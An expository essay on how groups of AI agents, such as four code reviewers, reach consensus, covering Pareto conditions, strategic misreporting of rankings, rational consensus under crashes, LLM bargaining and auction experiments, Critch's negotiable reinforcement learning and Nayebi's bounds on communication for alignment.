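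The errors were small but had significant effects. In the argumentation protocol, a concession should count if it is not open to objection *or* if nobody objects. Claude sometimes wrote "and" instead, which meant that far fewer concessions counted. In the voting protocol, Gemini left out the rule that clears each member's vote before a new round.

Omitting the rule would be a serious problem for the four reviewers. Suppose two of them vote "merge" and two vote "revise", so the author revises the change and the group votes again. If the old votes remain, a single new "merge" vote from a reviewer who had voted "revise" brings the count to three, although only that reviewer has approved the revised version. Every agent that applies the rules would get the same count, so agreement would still hold.

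A high score on test data shows that the rules worked on those runs, but it doesn't prove them correct. The voting data were synthetic, and a mistake that matters only in rare situations might never appear. Choosing the best model for each application also requires a hand-written specification to compare against, which a designer who needs genRTEC doesn't have. Kouvaras and colleagues plan to have software that processes the rules send feedback to the language model. That could catch a misplaced argument, but not an "and" that should be an "or", because the rule would still be well formed.

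The rules also take events, such as a member voting "aye", as given. They do not cover how software recognises a vote in a model's free text or whether the member had good reasons for voting that way.

A model checker can't detect a wrong requirement either, because it tests the protocol against whatever requirements the designer supplies. But a designer can test generated rules without a complete reference version by applying them to short invented runs whose correct result is obvious. For the reviewers, one run could have a unanimous vote to merge followed by a decision to reject, and another could have a second round in which nobody has voted yet. The rules are wrong if they accept the rejection or count any votes in the second round.

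## Requirements that are met while agents' goals are not

A group can satisfy its whole specification and still choose something that none of its members wants, because agreement, termination and validity do not refer to the agents' goals. Designers can add requirements that do, but then somebody has to tell the group what the goals are, and may be mistaken, dishonest or undecided about them.

### A verdict that everyone ranks last

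Suppose all four reviewers are correct and rank the verdicts as follows.

| Reviewers | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | merge | reject | revise |
| 3 and 4 | reject | merge | revise |

Four agents each propose their first choice among three verdicts. Strong validity restricts the decision only when all proposals are the same, and these differ, so it allows "revise". If all four decide on "revise", they satisfy agreement, termination and validity, even though each would have preferred either of the other two verdicts.

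A *Pareto condition* rules this out. It requires a decision to be *Pareto optimal*, meaning no alternative is better for some agent and worse for none. "Merge" is better than "revise" for all four reviewers, so "revise" fails. "Merge" and "reject" both pass, since switching from either one to the other makes two reviewers worse off.

Correct-proposal validity would also exclude "revise" here, but the two conditions can give different results. If all four reviewers ranked "revise" second, it would be a natural compromise that the Pareto condition allows, but correct-proposal validity would still exclude it because nobody proposed it. The reverse can happen when an agent is indifferent between two options. Suppose reviewer 1 proposes "merge" but would be just as happy with "revise", and the other three prefer "revise". Then "merge" has a correct proposer but is not Pareto optimal.

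A Byzantine reviewer makes the condition harder to guarantee. Suppose the network is partially synchronous, reviewer 4 is silent, and the others report these rankings:

- Reviewer 1: merge, revise, reject.
- Reviewer 2: revise, reject, merge.
- Reviewer 3: reject, merge, revise.

Reviewers 2 and 3 prefer "reject" to "merge". If reviewer 1 is faulty and reviewer 4 is correct but slow and shares their preference, then every correct reviewer prefers "reject" to "merge", so "merge" is inadmissible. The same reasoning rules out "revise", because reviewers 1 and 3 prefer "merge" to it, and "reject", because reviewers 1 and 2 prefer "revise" to it, so no verdict is safe. Adding a fifth reviewer solves the problem. When rankings contain no ties, the condition requires the same group sizes as correct-proposal validity.

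The group needs a full ranking from each reviewer, instead of a single verdict, to apply a Pareto condition. If a reviewer works for a person, either that person has to supply the ranking or the reviewer has to guess it.

### Rankings that agents have reason to falsify

Reviewers may not report their true rankings. Suppose the group gives each verdict two points for every first place and one for every second place, and breaks ties in favour of "revise", then "reject", then "merge". In the true rankings, shown in the table above, every reviewer puts "revise" last. A reviewer can help its favourite by moving the rival verdict from second place to last.

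| Who moves the rival verdict to last place | Merge | Reject | Revise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 6 | 0 | reject |
| Reviewer 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 | merge |
| Reviewers 1 and 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 | reject |
| All four | 4 | 4 | 4 | revise |

Reviewer 1 gains by lying if the others are honest, and reviewer 3 gains by lying in response. If all four lie, the group chooses "revise", the verdict they all actually rank last. A Pareto condition would not prevent this, because software can check it only against the reported rankings, where "revise" is second for everyone and therefore Pareto optimal.

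A different scoring system would not remove the problem in general. A *social-choice function* turns the agents' rankings into an outcome. It has the hyperproperty of being *incentive compatible* if no agent can do better by lying about its ranking. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, as stated in *Rational Consensus* (Halpern and Vilaça, 2020), a dictatorship is the only deterministic incentive-compatible function when there are at least three possible outcomes. A dictatorship adopts one particular agent's favourite and ignores the other rankings.

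The theorem assumes that agents may hold any ranking and that the rule uses no chance, so a designer can avoid its conclusion by changing either assumption. The median risk score resists misreporting because reviewers who prefer results closer to their own view can hold only some of the possible rankings. A majority vote also resists misreporting when there are only two verdicts. Gibbard showed that if the rule may use chance, the only incentive-compatible option is essentially a *random dictatorship*, which picks an agent at random and adopts its favourite.

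### Consensus among self-interested agents

In Halpern and Vilaça's model, an agent's utility is highest if the group adopts that agent's value, lower if the group adopts another value, and lowest if it reaches no consensus. Nothing else affects utility, including the number of messages the agent sends. The network is synchronous, and agents may crash but are not Byzantine. *Rational Uniform Consensus with General Omission Failures* (2022) uses the same three levels of utility for agents that may also fail to send or receive messages.

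In addition to the usual conditions, Halpern and Vilaça require *fairness*. If c of the n agents are nonfaulty and prefer some value, the group must adopt that value with probability at least c/n. Suppose three of four reviewers want "merge", one wants "reject" and nobody crashes. "Merge" must then win with probability at least 3/4 and "reject" with probability at least 1/4. These minimums add to one, so they are the exact probabilities, and the group must behave as if it picked a reviewer at random and adopted that reviewer's choice. A fair random pick gives no reviewer a reason to lie, because a reviewer's report matters only if that reviewer is picked, and then reporting its true favourite gets it the result it wants most.

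This simple solution fails when reviewers can crash. Suppose reviewer 4 wants "merge" and the others want "reject". If nobody crashes, "merge" must have a chance of winning. If reviewer 4 crashes before sending anything, the others never learn of "merge", so validity requires them to decide "reject". Between these two cases is a series of runs in which reviewer 4 crashes slightly later each time, after sending one more message. At some point in the series, a single extra message gives "merge" a chance. The reviewer that receives this message wants "reject", so it gains by acting as though the message never arrived.

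Halpern and Vilaça conclude that if even one agent might crash, no fair protocol can make honesty the best strategy in every circumstance. With a protocol that tolerates crashes, the group still reaches consensus despite this lie, which changes only which value it agrees on.

They therefore require only a *Nash equilibrium*. The designer assumes probabilities for the possible crashes and preferences, and honesty must be each agent's best strategy on average if the others are honest. A first attempt might have every agent announce its value and a random number, with the sum of the numbers selecting the winner. But suppose agent 2 crashes after sending its value only to agent 1. Agent 1 can then keep that value out of the draw by pretending to crash as well, which in a group of ten raises its own chance of winning from 1/10 to at least 1/9.

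Their full protocol closes such gaps, with f as the largest number of crashes it must tolerate:

1. Each agent sends its value to all the others. It also splits its random numbers into shares and gives one share to each agent. One share reveals nothing, but any two reveal the number, so nobody can predict the draw while it can still influence it.
2. For f + 1 rounds, the agents report which others have crashed. Every message carries a fresh random number, which an agent must quote to prove that it heard from the sender.
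3. At the end, the agents pool the shares. They find the first round in which nobody appeared to crash and draw a winner from the agents still active in that round. An agent that pretends to crash before then loses its own place in the draw.
4. An agent that notices a contradiction, or more than f apparent crashes, declares that there is no consensus, which is the outcome everyone likes least.

The protocol works if f + 1 < n, so four reviewers can tolerate two crashes. In a slightly extended version, the threat in the last step is also credible, because carrying it out is an agent's best response to a deviation.

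The result depends on two assumptions about crashes. First, all agents must be equally likely to fail in any given way, which is doubtful if some reviewers run on more reliable services than others. Second, a crash must be unlikely to leave only one agent with a piece of news. The probability of this must be at most one in eight while all four reviewers still seem to be working. Halpern and Vilaça believe that many practical systems meet both assumptions.

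The assumption about utilities may be harder to meet. A security reviewer might prefer no decision to merging a dangerous change, so the threat of no consensus would not deter it from deviating. The guarantee also covers only agents that deviate alone, not coalitions. A lottery is also poorly suited to code review. If one reviewer misreads the change, its choice still wins a quarter of the time, and a compromise that everyone ranks second never wins.

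The designer has to supply the crash probabilities, and the agents supply their preferences. Fairness and equilibrium make it pointless for an agent to lie about its preferences, but they do not ensure that those preferences match its user's. An agent that has misunderstood its user will truthfully report preferences that the user does not have.

### Language models that bargain and bid

Payments are another way to avoid the theorem. Suppose three agents value an item at 40, 65 and 90. In a *Vickrey auction*, each submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all bid truthfully, the third agent wins and pays 65. It would pay the same if it bid 70 or 100, and would miss a profitable purchase if it bid 60, so it can't do better than bid 90. The theorem does not apply because each agent cares only about whether it gets the item and what it pays.

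In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested whether language models act accordingly, using Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout on this auction and on a bargaining task. In some set-ups, software checked every message before delivering it and returned any that broke a rule. The table separates what their framework checks during a run from what they could only measure afterwards.

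| Task | Checked before delivery | Measured afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Turns are in order, the deadline is fixed, the agents' claims to an item do not exceed the whole, and no agent worsens its own offer twice in a row without giving a reason | Whether the deal makes the most of both agents' preferences |
| Auction | Only the auctioneer sees bids before the close, each revealed bid matches the sealed one, and the price follows the rule | Whether the winner bid its true value |

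The checks cover only the form and order of messages. The measurements require the agents' valuations, which the researchers knew because they had written them into the prompts. In a real negotiation, each user would have to supply their own agent's valuation, and the checking software would not have access to it.

The rule limiting claims may also do harm. Taken literally, it stops an agent from answering a demand for 70 per cent of an item with a demand for 40 per cent, because the two add up to more than 100 per cent. The agent that speaks first could then claim nearly everything.

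In the basic bargaining task, two agents divide 100 units of A and 100 units of B. The first agent gets two points per unit of A and one per unit of B, and the second agent gets the reverse. If they split both items equally, each gets 150 points. If the first takes all of A and the second takes all of B, each gets 200. The equal split is therefore not Pareto optimal, even though it looks fair. Efficiency in the next table is the agents' total score as a share of the best possible total, so an equal split scores 0.75.

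| Model | Set-up | Reached a deal | Mean efficiency of deals | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 0.753 | 0.102 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed message types | 100% | 0.758 | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed types and checks | 100% | 0.782 | 0.083 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 0.761 | 0.093 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed message types | 100% | 0.835 | 0.066 |
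| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed types and checks | 100% | 0.828 | 0.058 |

With fixed message types, every negotiation ended in a deal, but the average deal was not much better than an equal split. The agents had a requirement to agree and met it, while leaving most of the possible gain unclaimed. (The 90 per cent is too low. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three failed conversations and found that two had ended in agreements their software missed.)

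Efficiency is also an imperfect test of the Pareto condition. If the first agent takes everything, the total is 300 points and efficiency is again 0.75, yet this division is Pareto optimal because any other would give the first agent fewer points.

Albayaydh and Zhao consider the smaller spread of results the clearest benefit of the checks. The evidence is reasonable for the smaller model, whose standard deviation fell from 0.152 to 0.083. For Llama 4 Scout, it fell from 0.066 to 0.058 over 30 trials, which could easily be due to chance.

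In the auction, the agent with the highest valuation won all 30 trials with each model. Llama 4 Scout bid 90 every time. Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. Albayaydh and Zhao infer that an auction's guarantee does not automatically carry over to the behaviour of language models. This is right, but the auction did not fail. It makes truthful bidding the best policy, and Llama 3.1 8B did not follow that policy. Its errors didn't change the winner, and they would not have changed the price against truthful rivals. But if it had bid 100 against a rival bidding 95, it would have paid more than the item was worth.

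In a third task, three agents had to divide five jobs, and they succeeded in only 1 of 24 trials. The researchers could not establish why because they had not kept transcripts. Both models are small and came from the same provider, so the results may not hold for stronger models. With any model, the checks will not catch an agent that manipulates another through persuasive wording in a correctly formed message.

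### Bets inside a joint policy

Even when reports are honest, a Pareto condition can give strange results if the people concerned disagree about the facts. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two *principals*, the people or organisations that a machine serves. Together they choose a *policy*, which fixes what the machine will do after every possible series of observations. A policy is Pareto optimal if any policy that is better for one principal is worse for the other, with each principal judging by its own beliefs and goals.

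Suppose two farms share a robot that can work for only one of them tomorrow, and a day's work is worth the same to each in any weather. Farm A thinks the probability of rain is 0.8, and farm B thinks it is 0.4. If they toss a coin, each expects half a day's work. If they agree instead that the robot works for A when it rains and for B when it doesn't, A expects 0.8 of a day and B expects 0.6, so both prefer this policy to the coin toss.

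Critch derives the general rule in three steps.

1. A Pareto-optimal policy maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some weights w₁ and w₂. Here E₁[U₁] is the first principal's expected utility according to its own beliefs, and likewise for the second.
2. This is the same as planning for an imaginary world in which a biased coin has already decided, with probabilities w₁ and w₂, whose beliefs are true and whose goals count.
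3. As the machine makes observations, it learns about the coin by Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities. Each principal's weight is therefore multiplied by the probability that this principal had given to the observation.

The farms start with equal weights.

| Weather | A's weight | B's weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 2 to 1 |
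| No rain | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 1 to 3 |

So the robot favours whichever farm made the better forecast. If the farms had the same beliefs, both weights would always change by the same factor and their ratio would stay fixed. This special case is an older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, who recommended adding people's utilities with constant weights.

The shifts accumulate. If each farm makes the same forecast every day, ten rainy days bring the ratio to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the robot practically ignores B. If it rains on six of the ten days, the ratio is 64 to 81, close to where it started. Critch has much larger cases in mind, such as two nations that share control of a very powerful AI system. For them, a run of poor predictions could mean a lasting loss of influence.

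*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which constant weights do worse by the principals' own estimates. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it is red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. If it splits the cake, each gets 20. A robot with constant weights splits the cake when the weights are roughly equal and otherwise gives it all to the same person whatever the colour, so Alice and Bob can never both expect 27.

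### Spurious unanimity

Alice and Bob both prefer the bet because they hold contradictory beliefs. Economists call this *spurious unanimity*. As in the discursive dilemma, agreement on a conclusion hides disagreement about the reasons for it.

The objection is that such unanimity is not evidence of a real gain. Let p be the actual probability that the cake is red. Under the bet, Alice's average utility is 30p and Bob's is 30(1 − p). For both to get at least the 20 they would get from splitting, p would have to be at least 2/3 and at most 1/3, which is impossible. After the robot has seen the cake, one of them has 30 and the other nothing, so their total is 30 instead of 40. The farms lose nothing in total, because the robot does one day's work under either arrangement, but their expectations of 0.8 and 0.6 days add up to 1.4 days, which is more than the robot can work.

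One reply is that the principals have to accept a shared machine before it can serve them. They can judge an agreement only by what they believe when they make it, and each may refuse one that looks worse than an available alternative. Critch warns that principals who can't agree may build separate, competing machines, which between nations could mean an arms race. On this view, the condition describes what rational parties will accept, not how well they will turn out to have done.

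Another reply is that the disagreement has survived discussion. Both papers assume that each principal knows what the other believes and still does not want to change its mind. If Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, this assumption fails, and Alice might do better to offer him some control over the machine in return for his information. The reply rules out bets that rest on ignorance of the other side's view, but it does not make both forecasts right.

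A third response is to change the condition to *no-betting Pareto dominance*, which counts an alternative as an improvement only if everyone prefers it by their own beliefs and everyone would also gain under some single set of probabilities. The cake bet fails this test, as the calculation with p shows. The farms' bet also fails, since no probability of rain gives both farms more than half a day. Replacing "revise" with "merge" for the four reviewers passes, because that gain does not depend on disagreement about facts. Insurance can also pass, because two parties who dislike risk can both gain from sharing it even if they agree on the odds.

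Two companies that bargain as equals and can withstand losses have good reason to let their shared agent settle bets. The stricter test is safer for an agent that acts for people who never agreed to gamble, or for a long-lived system in which early losses of weight would be hard to reverse.

Every version requires a lot of information from the principals. Critch's rule requires each principal's utilities and probabilities for everything the machine might observe, and the principals must set the starting weights by bargaining. Pareto optimality alone doesn't determine these weights, since a policy that serves one principal and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal. Principals may have reason to misstate both their beliefs and their goals, which Critch lists as an unsolved problem. The no-betting test requires the same reports plus a search for suitable common probabilities. A designer who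 prefers constant weights must find someone whose forecast both principals will accept.

### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

The examples so far involved one verdict or one resource, but people usually want an AI system to meet many objectives at once, such as being helpful, honest and careful with private data. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asks how long it takes agents to coordinate on human preferences. Nayebi (2026) develops the answer in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treating coordination as a problem with N agents, some of them human, and M objectives.

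Each objective is a function that gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. Each agent has a prior probability for each state and private knowledge that rules some states out. The agents exchange messages, rule out more states and update their expected scores. They succeed if, for each of the M objectives and every pair of agents, the two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ, where ε and δ are small.

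For example, four reviewers might have to agree on how a change scores for security, speed and readability. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, their expected scores for each objective would have to be within 0.1 of one another with a probability above 95 per cent.

Nayebi proves that for some objectives and priors, every protocol needs at least on the order of

> M N² log(1/ε)

bits of communication. Twice as many objectives double this figure, and twice as many agents quadruple it. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 also doubles it. The bound is stronger for certain kinds of protocol. If each message can shift beliefs only by a limited factor, and the agents first construct a common prior by a particular method, the bound becomes

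> M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)),

where D is the number of states in the smallest task and ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are at the start.

These are worst cases. The original proof uses an especially hard instance with a uniform common prior and counts the communication pair by pair. Many problems are easier. For example, if the agents only have to agree on the average of their private numbers, one of them can collect the numbers and announce the result, so the number of messages grows in proportion to N.

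Nayebi also proves that agreement is possible, and gives a protocol for perfectly rational agents that needs at most on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. This upper bound is far above the general lower bound. For four agents and three objectives, with ε and δ both at 0.1, the lower bound is about 160 bits and the second term of the upper bound is about 4.4 billion messages, ignoring constant factors. The communication that a hard problem actually requires could lie anywhere between the two bounds.

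Agents with limited computing power have to estimate one another's expectations by sampling, and the upper bound on the work this takes grows exponentially. Even for two agents with one objective and very loose tolerances, it exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. The bound applies to one protocol that makes such agents look like perfect reasoners, so it doesn't prove that real agents need nearly that much work. A more informative result is that two agents whose priors differ only slightly, by ν, may need on the order of 1/ν samples before they can begin the exchange. If the difference concerns a danger that appears once in a million cases, they need about a million samples. Nayebi therefore advises developers to test the states that matter most for safety, since sampling all states evenly is likely to miss the dangerous ones.

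The model assumes, in the agents' favour, that they report honestly, reason correctly, and know how much information each of the others has. Nayebi argues that dishonesty or noise can only make agreement harder, so the lower bounds are also a warning for real systems. That holds for the hardest problems, but it doesn't show that the problems developers face are among them.

Nayebi's main conclusion is that encoding all human values is inherently intractable and that people should agree on a small set of objectives first. Whether encoding them all is intractable depends on how many values there are. In the general bound, the work required grows only in proportion to the number of objectives, M, so a hundred objectives take at least a hundred times as much work as one, which may be quite manageable. The work becomes prohibitive if the number of objectives, or of relevant states, is exponentially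 large.

The model also leaves out how to weigh the objectives against each other, which the agents would still have to decide. Reviewers who agree on a change's scores for security and speed may still prefer different verdicts because they disagree about which matters more. Treating the overall ranking as one more objective would require someone to state the trade-off.

Nayebi suggests compressing the list of objectives, delegating some of them, or introducing them gradually. All three reduce communication, but people have to decide which objectives to list and who makes the delegated choices. That is another joint decision, and the participants have reason to exaggerate the importance of their own objectives. If the reviewers' users leave privacy off the list to save time, the reviewers can agree on every remaining score and merge a change that leaks personal data.
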